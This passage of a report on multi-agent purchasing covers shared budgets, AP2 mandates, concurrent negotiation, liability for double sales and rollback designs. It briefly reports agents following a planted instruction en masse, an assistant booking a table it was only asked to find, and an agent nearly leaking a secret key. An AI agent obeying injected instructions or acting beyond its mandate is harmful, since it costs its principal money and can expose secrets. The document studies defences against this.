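The third case is the hardest to prevent. Each order's charge is calculated as if its loss were independent of the others. But if all 50 agents buy the same kind of goods for the same reason, they may have trouble reselling the goods at the same time. With recovery at 25%, a $15,000 order loses $11,250 on average, but its charge is only $7,800. If such orders used up the whole $250,000 budget, the average loss would be about $360,000, while the ledger still showed the company within its limit. Raising the charges helps only if the runtime detects the change almost immediately. After a delay of ten steps, the result was no better than if the runtime had never detected the change.

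Charging too much is easier to detect, because the runtime visibly refuses good orders. At four times the correct charge, the company completed only 5% of the value its agents proposed. Mohammadi recommends erring towards charging too much and taking the charge from a trusted register of action types, so that an agent can't choose its own. The runtime should charge anything it doesn't recognise at the highest rate that could apply.

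When the charges were right, distinguishing refundable from final payments let the fleet complete 1.8 times as much business as it did under a cap on the face value of orders. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types of payment became more alike.

All these results come from a simulation in which a program generated the orders and Mohammadi chose the prices, the recovery rates and the timing of the burst. The simulation shows that individual checks can fail badly and that a shared budget fixes this if the charges are right, but it can't show how often real fleets would behave this way.

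Mohammadi also looked for shared behaviour in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, when agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. This supports the idea that one event can influence many agents at once. But the runs came from separate tests, so they provide little evidence about whether a company's losses would rise together.

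Ana would keep her spending limit and add a limit on losses. If $1,000 is all she has, a refundable monitor still uses up $600 of it until the refund arrives. A second limit of, say, $300 on money she couldn't get back would let her agents buy the monitor but stop them from booking the stand without asking her.

### What AP2 specifies

Ana's runtime can enforce a limit on payments that go through it, but payment companies also need a way to check what her agents may spend. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for this. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

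AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. An open mandate sets limits for purchases the agent may make later, when the user is away. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a limit on the size of a single payment and, for a mandate that an agent can use repeatedly, a cumulative budget. The rule for the budget is

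new payment + total of earlier payments under this mandate ≤ maximum.

Suppose Ana gives her purchasing agent a reusable mandate for $1,000. After a $600 monitor and a $300 tablet, a $150 chair would bring the total to $1,050, so the payment should fail. AP2 requires each approved payment to be added to the running total. The rule doesn't cover subtracting an amount, for example after a refund.

The definition also doesn't specify who keeps the running total. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, to check every limit in the mandate before it releases the means to pay. The card network has the same duty where it takes part. Neither can check a cumulative limit without the running total, so each has to keep the total or get it from someone who does. Whoever keeps the total has to check it against the limit and update it in a single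 step.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shopping agent must not sign overlapping purchases under one open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one. A missing reply doesn't count as a rejection, so this rule guards against the early refund that Zhu and Wang describe. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model. It therefore treats every language model as a possible attacker and requires software to protect the receipts from the model. Wallets, networks and payment processors may also refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

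One version of this rule, in the v0.2 specification, bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected. Read literally, that would stop an agent from using a reusable mandate for monthly payments after the first one succeeded. Under the more workable rule in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent reduces what it may still do under a mandate after each successful receipt.

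The larger gap for Ana is that AP2 counts spending separately for each mandate and ties each open mandate to one agent's key. If she gives two agents a $1,000 mandate each, they can spend $2,000 in total without either exceeding its limit. Two $500 mandates would keep the total at $1,000, but this is escrow, with the same loss of flexibility, and neither agent could buy the $600 monitor. To let one of them buy it, Ana would have to approve a new mandate and make sure the old ones could no longer be used to spend the same money.

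AP2 allows others to define new kinds of limit, so someone could define one that covers a whole fleet of agents. But a wallet must reject any payment whose mandate contains a limit it doesn't recognise, so the new limit would work only with wallets that support it. If Ana's agents used several wallets, those wallets would also need to share a running total of the agents' spending.

Version 0.2 leaves out of scope how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another, how an agent chooses between mandates, and how the parties resolve a dispute. It does define the signed records that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

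Ana can close part of this gap herself. AP2 suggests having ordinary software check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. If her runtime holds the keys for all her agents, that software can also reserve the money from one central balance before it signs. The work agent's bank transfer for a trade-fair stand doesn't go through AP2, so the same check would have to be added there.

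## How can several agents negotiate for one purchase without buying twice?

A central balance stops Ana's agents from overspending but not from buying the same thing twice, because two $300 tablets fit within $1,000. The risk grows when several agents negotiate for one purchase. Suppose Ana needs a used tablet by Friday. Her purchasing agent finds five suitable sellers and starts a helper agent to bargain with each.

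### Why two sellers can accept at once

Nguyen and Jennings point out in *Coordinating multiple concurrent negotiations* that a good price from one seller lets the buyer bargain harder with the others. Parallel talks also save time. But according to *Parallelism or Concession?*, approaching sellers one at a time would be at least as good if Ana could retry a failed negotiation immediately and at almost no cost. She could then stop at the first success.

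As the deadline approaches, all five helpers might offer $300 on the same afternoon, and two sellers might accept within the same minute. If the offers were binding, Ana would owe $600 for two tablets, even though every helper followed its instructions.

*A heuristic model for concurrent bilateral negotiations in incomplete information settings* (Nguyen, 2005) avoids buying twice by splitting agreement into two steps. One side accepts, but there is no deal until the other side acknowledges the acceptance, and either side can withdraw before then. Ana's registry could keep one record for the tablet she needs and let a helper acknowledge an acceptance only after placing a hold on that record. The other helpers would then withdraw from their negotiations.

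This works only if the sellers know that Ana still has to confirm. On a marketplace where the seller's acceptance closes the sale, her agents would have to make their offers one at a time.

### Keeping one deal while looking for a better one

If Ana waits until Friday to confirm anything, all the sellers may have found other buyers. In *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, Nguyen and Jennings instead let a buyer make a provisional deal and keep bargaining with other sellers. Either side can cancel the deal for a fee. If neither has done so by the deadline, the deal becomes final.

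Their 2004 design has one negotiator per seller and a coordinator that chooses bargaining strategies and tells the negotiators about better deals. A third part, the commitment manager, decides when to accept a deal and when to leave one. The fee for leaving is

fee = U × [r₀ + (t − t₀)/(T − t₀) × (r₁ − r₀)].

U is the value of the deal on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate rises from r₀ at time t₀, when the parties make the deal, to r₁ at the deadline T. Suppose the parties make a deal worth 0.58 at time 6, the deadline is 10, and the rate rises from 5% to 10%. The fee for leaving is about 0.036 at time 7 and about 0.051 at time 9. It rises because the other side has less time to find a replacement.

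The manager accepts a new offer only if it passes two tests:

1. If the buyer already has a deal, the new offer must be worth more than that deal plus the fee for leaving it.
2. The manager subtracts any fee from the offer's value, divides the result by the best value it predicts for the other sellers' next offers, and multiplies by the share of the time that has passed. The result must exceed a set threshold.

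In one of their examples, the buyer has a deal worth 0.21 when another seller offers 0.23. Leaving the first deal would cost 0.026, more than the 0.02 gain, so the buyer stays. The first seller then withdraws and pays 0.0315. At time 5 of 6, a third seller offers 0.40, and the manager predicts that the best value available elsewhere is 0.391. The second test gives 0.40/0.391 × 5/6 ≈ 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the buyer accepts.

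### What the experiments found

Nguyen and Jennings simulated negotiations with up to 30 sellers and averaged the results of 1,000 runs for each setting. After making a deal, a seller sometimes received an outside offer of the highest possible value. "Loyal" sellers always turned it down, and "loose" sellers always took it.

High fees hurt the buyer. As the fee rose from 5% to 100% of the deal's value, the share of negotiations with loose sellers that ended in a deal fell from 97% to 84%. The average value of the final deal fell from 0.61 to 0.46, and even with loyal sellers it fell from 0.63 to 0.40. A high fee kept the buyer in early, poorer deals, and a loose seller could then leave when it was too late for the buyer to find another. However, a loose seller left for any better offer, so the experiments may understate how well a high fee would deter real sellers.

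Nguyen also let the buyer hold up to four provisional deals at once. With loose sellers, a second deal increased the number of final agreements by 2% and changed their value little. A third cut the value by 8%, and a fourth by another 16%, because the buyer had to pay to leave the extra deals. With loyal sellers, one deal was best. If Ana's agents keep a backup seller, they should therefore reserve enough money for one tablet and the fee for leaving the other deal.

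The evidence on how selective a buyer should be is inconsistent. In the 2004 results, patient buyers got better deals than greedy buyers and at least as many of them, but the paper's conclusion recommends being greedy to a buyer that wants more agreements. In his thesis, Nguyen reports that patient buyers got fewer agreements. In another test in the thesis, a higher threshold reduced the value of the final deal.

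### A price for withdrawing

The withdrawal fee comes from levelled commitment contracts. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes these as contracts that either side can leave for any reason by paying a penalty agreed in advance. Its main analysis keeps the penalty constant over time.

One of their examples shows how both sides can gain. A buyer expects to find a price between 0 and 100 elsewhere, and a seller expects an outside offer between 0 and 110, with all values in each range equally likely. No binding contract suits both, because the buyer won't pay more than the average outside price of 50 and the seller won't accept less than the average outside offer of 55.

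Sandholm and Lesser then set a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal penalty of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the seller's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each can still take an unusually good outside offer.

Sandholm and Lesser suggest that a buyer could use such contracts to make offers to several sellers and then withdraw from all but one, without checking beforehand whether it could keep every promise. Ana would pay to resolve conflicts instead of preventing them, and this would work only with sellers who had agreed to the penalty. Without a penalty clause, her right to withdraw depends on the law.

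### Why each side may wait for the other

A party that wants to leave may do better by waiting, because if the other side leaves first, the waiting party collects a penalty instead of paying one. In the example above, the seller has to decide first. If its outside offer is 80, leaving would bring it 80 − 20 = 60 after the penalty, more than the contract price of 52.5.

But there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will find a price below 22.5 and leave. The seller would then keep its outside offer of 80 and collect 30. Staying is therefore worth

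0.225 × (80 + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5 ≈ 65.4,

so the seller stays. It leaves only for an offer above 87.0, whereas a seller that ignored the buyer's possible withdrawal would leave for anything above 72.5. This can keep a contract alive even when both sides would be better off if one of them left. Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled commitment can still benefit both sides despite this waiting.

The procedure for withdrawing affects how reluctant each party is to withdraw. For a given chance that the other side will withdraw, a party is most reluctant if it has to announce its decision first, and least reluctant if both sides decide at the same time and neither pays when both withdraw. To stop either side from waiting to see the other's decision, the two can exchange encrypted decisions and then reveal the keys.

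The calculation assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to get various outside offers. Ana's agents would rarely know this about a stranger selling a tablet. Nguyen and Jennings' manager doesn't estimate the chance that a seller will withdraw, so it can't judge when waiting is worthwhile, although its rising fee makes waiting more expensive.

### How many negotiators should Ana start?

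Ana can also reduce surplus deals by starting fewer negotiations. *Parallelism or Concession?* presents an optimiser called CANO that chooses the number of negotiators and the highest price they may agree to. It assumes that the negotiators all start together and have no time for a second round. The table lists CANO's variables, with invented values for Ana's tablet.

| Symbol | Meaning | Ana's tablet |
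|---|---|---|
| N | Suitable sellers | 5 |
| m | Negotiators, one per seller | To be decided |
| b | Price cap | $300 |
| q | Chance that a given seller accepts the cap | 0.4 |
| V | Value of the purchase before paying for it | $400 |
| L | Loss if every negotiation fails | $50 |
| κ | Cost of each negotiator | $2 |
| δ | Cost of each acceptance beyond the first | $40 |

The acceptance curve gives q for each possible cap. A seller refuses with probability 1 − q, so if sellers decide independently, all m refuse with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore

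S = 1 − (1 − q)^m.

On average, mq sellers accept. Ana can use one acceptance whenever there is at least one, which happens with probability S. The expected number of surplus acceptances is what remains:

D = mq − [1 − (1 − q)^m].

With two negotiators, S = 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and D = 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. With five, S = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92 and D ≈ 2 − 0.92 = 1.08. To find the chance of at least two acceptances, subtract the chances of none and of exactly one:

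1 − (1 − q)^m − mq(1 − q)^(m−1).

With five negotiators, Ana would nearly always get a tablet, but about 66% of the time she would also have to turn down at least one seller.

### When to stop adding negotiators

CANO combines these quantities into an expected payoff:

payoff = (V − b)S − L(1 − S) − κm − δD.

The first term is Ana's gain from buying a tablet at the cap, and the second is her expected loss from not getting one. The others are the cost of the negotiators and the cost of surplus acceptances.

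| Negotiators | Chance of a deal | Surplus acceptances | Chance of at least two | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 0% | $8.00 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.16 | 16% | $35.60 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.42 | 35% | $44.96 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.73 | 52% | $43.38 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.08 | 66% | $35.23 |

At this cap, Ana does best with three negotiators. A fourth helps only if its seller accepts and the first three refuse, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6³ ≈ 8.6%. Ana then gains $100 and avoids a $50 loss, so the expected benefit is about $12.96. But the fourth seller also has a 31.4% chance of accepting when Ana already has a deal, at an expected cost of $12.54. The negotiator itself costs $2, which brings the total expected cost to $14.54, more than the benefit.

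In general, CANO stops at the smallest m for which

(V + L + δ − b) × q(1 − q)^m ≤ κ + δq,

or at N if it runs out of sellers first. The left side shrinks with every added negotiator, while the right side stays the same.

### Why more negotiators justify a lower cap

With one negotiator, Ana has to offer enough to make that seller likely to accept, but with five she can offer less because only one seller has to accept. If the sellers' minimum prices are spread evenly between $200 and $450, the best caps are roughly as follows.

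| Negotiators | Best cap | Chance that each seller accepts | Chance of a deal | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $325 | 50% | 50% | $11 |
| 3 | $280 | 32% | 69% | $50 |
| 5 | $260 | 24% | 75% | $64 |

Five negotiators now do better than three, because a lower cap also reduces surplus acceptances. The stopping rule applies only while the cap stays fixed, so Ana's agent should choose the cap and the number of negotiators together.

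The proof that adding negotiators never raises the best cap assumes an acceptance curve on which each further increase in q costs at least as much as the last. In the paper's main example, with 20 sellers, the best cap falls from about 1.04 times the average minimum price with one negotiator to 0.65 times with thirteen, who still have about a 90% chance of a deal.

CANO was tested on 1,944 invented markets, with no language models or real sellers. Using a single negotiator with the best cap achieved 61% of CANO's gain over cancelling the purchase, and contacting every seller achieved 86%. No other rule could score higher than CANO, because CANO maximises the same formula that scored the results. The percentages show how much a simpler rule loses if the model is right.

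### When sellers refuse together

A shortage could make all five sellers raise their minimum prices at once. In the extreme case, either all five accept Ana's $300 or none do. The chance of a deal then stays at 40% no matter how many sellers her agents contact, and five negotiators produce an average of 1.6 surplus acceptances. Her expected payoff falls from $35 to −$64, which is worse than the $50 loss from giving up immediately.

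*Parallelism or Concession?* tested a less extreme version, with a correlation of 0.7 between sellers. A plan for 14 negotiators that assumed independence earned 0.042 times the average minimum price. It would have earned 0.519 if the sellers had been independent. A planner that accounted for the correlation used four negotiators with a higher cap and earned 0.169. Ana's agent should therefore contact fewer sellers if they all depend on the same supplier.

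Errors in the acceptance curve mattered less in the tests. A curve estimated from 25 past sellers lowered the buyer's profit by an average of 0.069, and one estimated from 1,000 lowered it by 0.003. But the planner had each past seller's true minimum price. Ana's records would show only that a seller had refused $280 or accepted $300, and a seller who accepted $300 might also have accepted $250.

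The curve can also change between purchases. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) studies sellers that use language models to negotiate with several buyers at once. A seller with another buyer waiting may refuse a price it accepted last week. CANO treats the curve as fixed during a purchase and doesn't model sellers that change their strategies.

### What dropped deals cost sellers

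A provisional deal can cost a seller money even if Ana never pays for the tablet, because the seller may turn away other buyers or start preparing the order. In the 14-negotiator plan above, 65% of simulated orders produced at least two acceptances when sellers were independent. So the plan that is best for the buyer can routinely disappoint sellers.

CANO's δ can include this harm, but only if someone sets it high enough. Suppose each dropped deal costs a seller $40 and Ana pays $10 of that. With the cap at $300, Ana would use all five negotiators under the stopping rule if δ is $10, but only three if δ is $40. Moving from three to five earns Ana about $10 more on average, while the dropped sellers' unpaid losses rise by about $20.

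One remedy is to set the withdrawal fee equal to the other side's loss. Ponka (2009), in *Commitment Models and Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation Strategies in Dynamic Service Markets*, explains that a party then withdraws only if it gains more than the other side loses. But a buyer who will be fully compensated if the seller withdraws has little reason to prefer a reliable seller. According to Ponka, the fee that leads to the best decisions about withdrawing can therefore differ from the fee that leads to the best choice of partner.

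*Parallelism or Concession?* recommends limiting how often agents contact each seller and clearly distinguishing tentative agreements from binding ones. Ana's helpers could tell each seller in their first message that she is talking to other sellers and will confirm one deal by 5 pm. The sellers could then keep their tablets on sale until she confirms.

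## Who is bound by conflicting promises, and how can they be repaired?

Ana loses little by dropping a provisional deal, but her agents may make two final deals before anyone notices. Suppose she asks both her purchasing agent and her work agent to find a buyer for her old bicycle, and neither places a hold in the registry. At 10:00 the purchasing agent sells it to a student for $400. At 10:20 the work agent, which has no record of that sale, sells it to a courier for $450. Only one buyer can have the bicycle, but Ana may owe something to both.

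### If Ana's sellers were people

Courts developed agency law, the law on acting for someone else, for human agents, so we start with two human assistants. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law, though it doesn't bind them. Under § 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an assistant has **actual authority** if the assistant reasonably believes, from what Ana has said or done, that Ana wants the sale. Under § 2.03, an assistant has **apparent authority** if the buyer reasonably believes that the assistant may act for Ana, and the belief traces back to something Ana said or did. An email from Ana to the courier saying "my assistant is handling the sale" would be enough. Either kind of authority lets the assistant bind Ana.

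The first sale was authorized, because Ana had asked for it. Whether the second was authorized depends on what the other assistant knew. Under § 3.09, actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The sale to the student is such a change, but an assistant with no way of knowing about it can't draw that conclusion. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, supports this reading, because it bases authority on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. The second assistant therefore probably still had actual authority at 10:20.

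Suppose the second assistant had read about the student and sold the bicycle anyway. Its actual authority had ended, but under § 3.11 its apparent authority lasts until the buyer can no longer reasonably believe the assistant is authorized to sell.

| What the second assistant knew | What the courier knew | Does the second sale bind Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the student | Nothing about the student | Yes, through actual authority |
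| The bicycle had gone | Ana had said the assistant could sell it | Yes, through apparent authority |
| The bicycle had gone | Only the assistant's own claim to act for Ana | Probably not |
| The bicycle had gone | The bicycle had gone | Probably not |

In the second case, the assistant has broken the duty in § 8.09 to stay within actual authority. Ana could claim her loss from the assistant, but she would still be liable to the courier. A seller who can't deliver usually owes money, such as the extra cost of buying a similar bicycle elsewhere, so Ana wouldn't have to find a second bicycle.

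An older Minnesota Supreme Court case, *Ahern v. Baker* (1885), came out differently. A landowner authorised two agents on the same day to sell the same land. One sold it that day. The other, who had no notice of the sale, contracted with a second buyer the next day, and that buyer sued for damages when the owner refused to go ahead. The court ruled against the buyer, holding that the first sale had ended the other agent's authority even without notice, and that anyone dealing with an agent authorised for a single transaction took that risk. A court that followed the Restatement would probably favour the second buyer, so Ana shouldn't count on *Ahern* to free her from the courier.

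### What Ana counts as knowing

The law may also treat Ana as knowing facts that only her assistants know. Under § 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal has notice of what an agent knows, or has reason to know, if it matters to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers opened packages of shingles whose wrappers carried the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause. The court held that the homeowners couldn't plead ignorance of those terms. Similarly, if Ana's assistant reads the exclusivity clause in her sportswear contract and never mentions it, she can't tell the brand that she didn't know about it.

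A principal is generally treated as knowing what her agents know, but they aren't treated as knowing what she knows, according to *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* by DeMott (2003), who led the drafting of the Restatement. Ana therefore counts as knowing about the student, but her second assistant doesn't. If that assistant honestly tells the courier that the bicycle is available, the first assistant's knowledge doesn't make the statement a lie by the second.

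Ana can't exploit this by keeping her assistants ignorant. DeMott explains that a principal may be liable for fraud if she withholds a fact from an agent, knowing that the agent will mislead someone as a result. Ana can keep her lowest acceptable price from the assistant that talks to buyers, but she can't hide the first sale from it so that it will go on selling.

However, a principal doesn't count as knowing something her agent has forgotten by the time the agent acts, though some courts presume that an agent remembers recent information. She also doesn't count as knowing what an agent must keep confidential for another client or, in most cases, what an agent knows while working wholly against her. The rule on forgetting is hard to apply to software, because a language model may lose a fact when its context fills up while the runtime's log still contains it. A court could reasonably decide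 that Ana had reason to know what was in her own log.

### When software makes the promise

Ana's actual sellers are programs, and a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, according to a textbook on agency law (Kleinberger, 2011). The Restatement's definition of agency likewise requires one "person" to act for another. The rules on authority therefore don't apply directly, and other laws have to connect Ana to what her software does.

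In the United States, the main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the act's rule on automated transactions, which is *Section 14* in the Massachusetts version, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Although the act calls these programs agents, it treats them as tools, so an order that Ana's software places counts as her own.

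On this approach, the two sales look much as they would if Ana had emailed both buyers herself. It doesn't help her that the work agent had no information about the student. The reasoning in *Ahern* is also harder to apply, because a tool has no authority that the first sale could end. A court might still borrow ideas from agency law. Section 14 establishes only that a contract can form. It doesn't determine which buyer has priority or how much compensation is due.

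UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting gives Ana one possible defence. Article 7 attributes her software's actions to her, but under Article 8 the other party can't rely on an action if two things are true:

1. Ana could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The courier's purchase meets neither part of the defence, because anyone who sets two agents to sell one bicycle can expect a double sale, and the courier had no sign that anything was wrong. The defence would suit a different mistake, such as an agent selling the bicycle for $4 to a buyer who could see that the price was an error.

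The Model Law also covers messages that change or end a contract. If the work agent offers the courier $100 to cancel, that offer is Ana's too, so her runtime has to check repair offers as carefully as sales. Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't in itself excuse breaking a legal rule, unless another law provides otherwise.

*Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) recounts a smaller dispute of this kind. An investor asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee. Under Articles 7 and 8, he would probably owe the restaurant, which had no reason to suspect a mistake. He might have a claim against the assistant's maker, depending on their contract and other laws.

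The Model Law applies only in countries that enact it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new Commonwealth model law meant to help member states adopt the UNCITRAL Model Law and other recent UNCITRAL texts. Vogel reports that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. None of these reforms deals specifically with two agents that make incompatible promises for one person, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

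Some scholars would still use agency law as a guide. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses it to analyse how much discretion an AI agent has and whether it may delegate work. But he doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. If the work agent ignores Ana's instructions, she can't recover money from it by suing, as she could try to do with a human assistant.

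### Which buyer gets it?

Even if both contracts bind Ana, a court may have to decide who gets the thing itself. Land law has well-developed rules for this, because two people often claim the same plot and a public register shows earlier sales. Suppose Ana's agents sell a plot of land to one buyer on Monday and to another on Tuesday, and both pay. There are three common rules:

- **First to register.** Whoever registers first wins, even if that buyer knew about the other sale.
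- **Later buyer without notice.** Tuesday's buyer wins if there was no registration to find on Tuesday and the buyer didn't otherwise know about Monday's sale.
- **Both conditions.** Tuesday's buyer wins only by buying without notice and also registering first.

| What happened | First to register | Later buyer without notice | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's buyer didn't know and registered first | Tuesday's buyer | Tuesday's buyer | Tuesday's buyer |
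| Tuesday's buyer didn't know, but Monday's buyer registered first, on Wednesday | Monday's buyer | Tuesday's buyer | Monday's buyer |
| Tuesday's buyer knew and registered first | Tuesday's buyer | Monday's buyer | Monday's buyer |

Notice of an earlier sale can matter even before the land changes hands. In *Peterson v. O'Connor* (Minnesota, 1909), an authorised agent contracted to sell some land, and a second buyer who knew of the sale then contracted for the same land. The first buyer was the "equitable owner", the person entitled to the land although formal title had not yet passed.

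An agent's knowledge can also affect the result. DeMott imagines an art collector whose agent buys a site for a museum. The agent knows that someone else has an unregistered claim on the site but doesn't tell the collector. The collector takes the site subject to that claim, as if she had known about it herself. So if Tuesday's buyer used an agent who had heard about Monday's sale, that buyer might lose under the last two rules.

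Most bicycles have no public register. The rules for goods vary and may depend on who took delivery in good faith. Ana's own registry doesn't settle the matter, because the courier can't see it and so has no notice of its contents. It can still prove when each sale took place. Whichever buyer gets the bicycle, the other may have a claim for money.

### Six steps to repair the conflict

Ana should act in this order, because a mistake early on can make the later steps more expensive.

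1. **Stop further promises.** The runtime marks the bicycle as unavailable, cancels messages it hasn't sent and withdraws open offers. Ana keeps the bicycle until she has decided who gets it. With human assistants, she would also have to tell the people they had been dealing with. Under § 3.10, revoking an agent's authority takes effect only once the agent has notice, and apparent authority can last even longer.

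2. **Establish which promises are binding.** Ana or an agent collects the exact messages and checks their conditions and deadlines. If the student had to pay by noon and didn't, that promise may have lapsed and the conflict is over. If the answer is unclear, the registry should treat the promise as binding until someone can settle the question.

3. **Choose which promise to keep.** The choice comes after the legal check, so that Ana doesn't disappoint one buyer to keep a promise she no longer owes to the other.

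4. **Seek a release or new terms.** An agent asks the other buyer before cancelling anything. Only that buyer, or someone the buyer has authorised, can release Ana, a rule that some models got wrong in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. If Ana offers another bicycle instead, the agent first places a hold on it. The message should make clear that the old promise ends only when the new one begins. The agent should ask one buyer at a time, because if both agree to withdraw, Ana has no sale.

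5. **Compensate.** Ana returns any payment and covers the loss she is responsible for. If the contract sets a withdrawal fee, the agent starts with that. Refunds and compensation are payments like any other, so they need their own budget checks and idempotency keys.

6. **Correct the record.** The runtime marks the promise as released or broken and links it to the settlement, but doesn't delete it. It also records that both agents sold the bicycle without a hold, so that Ana can close that gap.

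Asking to be released from a promise before offering money can save a payment. The courier may already have found another bicycle, or may prefer to wait a week for a better one.

### Which promise should Ana keep?

Suppose a similar bicycle costs $480 elsewhere. The student would have to pay $80 more than agreed. The courier would pay $30 more and also need to hire a bicycle for three days at $40 a day, for a total loss of $150. If Ana pays the disappointed buyer's whole loss, the choice looks like this:

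| | Keep the student's sale | Keep the courier's sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ana receives | $400 | $450 |
| Ana pays the other buyer | $150 | $80 |
| Ana has left | $250 | $370 |

Under an **earliest promise** rule, the student gets the bicycle. Agents can apply this rule quickly, and it gives them no reason to drop an old promise when a better offer arrives. Ana must define when a promise begins, since one buyer may have received the first offer and the other may have accepted first. The rule also doesn't account for the harm of breaking a promise, so it would have Ana keep a coffee date she arranged on Monday and miss a printing deadline she accepted on Tuesday.

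If Ana keeps the promise whose breach would cause the **largest loss**, the courier gets the bicycle. This does less damage if the loss estimates are right, but the courier has a reason to exaggerate. The answer also depends on whose losses Ana counts. If she counts only what she would have to pay, she will favour companies with large penalty clauses over individuals who are unlikely to sue.

This rule should rank only promises Ana has already made. If it also counted income from new deals, as the formula by Chalmers and colleagues does, a collector's later offer of $600 could justify breaking the sale to the student. Ana may not want agents that would break any promise for a higher offer.

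The third option is to let the **principal decide**. Ana may know that the student is a neighbour or that the courier could borrow a bicycle from a friend. But she may be slow to reply, and each day's delay could cost the courier another $40. She may also favour whichever buyer pays her more.

The best arrangement is probably for the runtime to keep the earliest promise when the losses are small or nearly equal, and to ask Ana about the rest. Its message should show both promises, the estimated losses and a deadline for her answer. If she doesn't reply in time, the runtime could keep the promise that would do more harm to break. These rules don't change the law, so if one buyer already has a better legal claim to the thing, Ana has to respect it.

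### Undoing a chain of actions

By the time Ana notices the conflict, the work agent may have done more than make a promise. Suppose it has taken a $100 deposit from the courier, used part of it to book a delivery van, and emailed the delivery time. Database researchers have a method for such chains called a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Each step has a compensating action:

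| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| T₁: take the deposit | C₁: refund the deposit |
| T₂: book the van | C₂: cancel the van, perhaps for a fee |
| T₃: email the delivery time | C₃: email a correction |

If the agent abandons the sale after T₃, it runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Here, the van company's refund may cover part of the deposit. If T₂ fails because no van is available, the agent only needs to run C₁.

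A correction can't undo everything the courier did after reading the email. A saga also relies on every compensating action succeeding, but the van company can refuse a refund, and the courier can refuse to release Ana from the sale.

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore treats actions differently according to whether anyone can reverse them.

| Kind of action | While the task is under way | If the task fails |
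|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as booking a refundable van | Atomix lets it happen immediately | It runs the compensating action |
| Easy to delay, such as editing a draft listing | It sets the change aside | It discards the change |
| Irreversible, such as sending an email | It holds the action back | It never carries out the action |

The agent gets the van company's real confirmation, but its email is held, and it gets only a notice saying so. Atomix sends the email once the agent has finished and no earlier conflicting work remains. If the task fails, Atomix cancels the van and discards the email. It then reports whether the clean-up worked, whether an irreversible action took effect, or whether something remains unresolved, such as a cancellation fee. Ana needs to see the unresolved cases because she may still owe money for them.

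Atomix stopped all 500 unwanted emails in a test where an ordinary saga let 400 through. A method that restored an earlier checkpoint and tried again let 200 through, because the second attempt could repeat an email from the first. Two other methods also stopped all 500, but they required developers to write more code for each tool.

Even the best recovery method left many tasks needing attention when Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated retail customer-service tasks. They deliberately set a high failure rate, making each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. With Atomix, 57% of the tasks succeeded without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring a checkpoint achieved 53%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Six other methods, including sagas, achieved between 0% and 7%.

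*Cordon* is stricter about outside actions. It makes file changes in a private copy and holds every outgoing action in an outbox, even those that an outside service could later reverse. When the task is complete, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

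Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message might reveal the key. In 45 risky workflows, *Cordon* blocked the harmful action every time. Defences modelled on existing products blocked 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the damage. The researchers designed these workflows around leaked secrets and dangerous file changes, so the result doesn't show how well *Cordon* would catch a double sale. To do that, it would need a rule that Ana has only one bicycle and a record of what her other agents had sold.

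The two designs suit different parts of Ana's work. If the outbox holds a van booking until the task ends, the agent can't find out before then whether a van is available. Atomix can make the booking immediately, but Ana may have to pay to cancel it. Neither design can hold back every message in a negotiation, because the courier has to receive an offer before replying to it.

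## Should an agent check existing obligations before it binds its principal?

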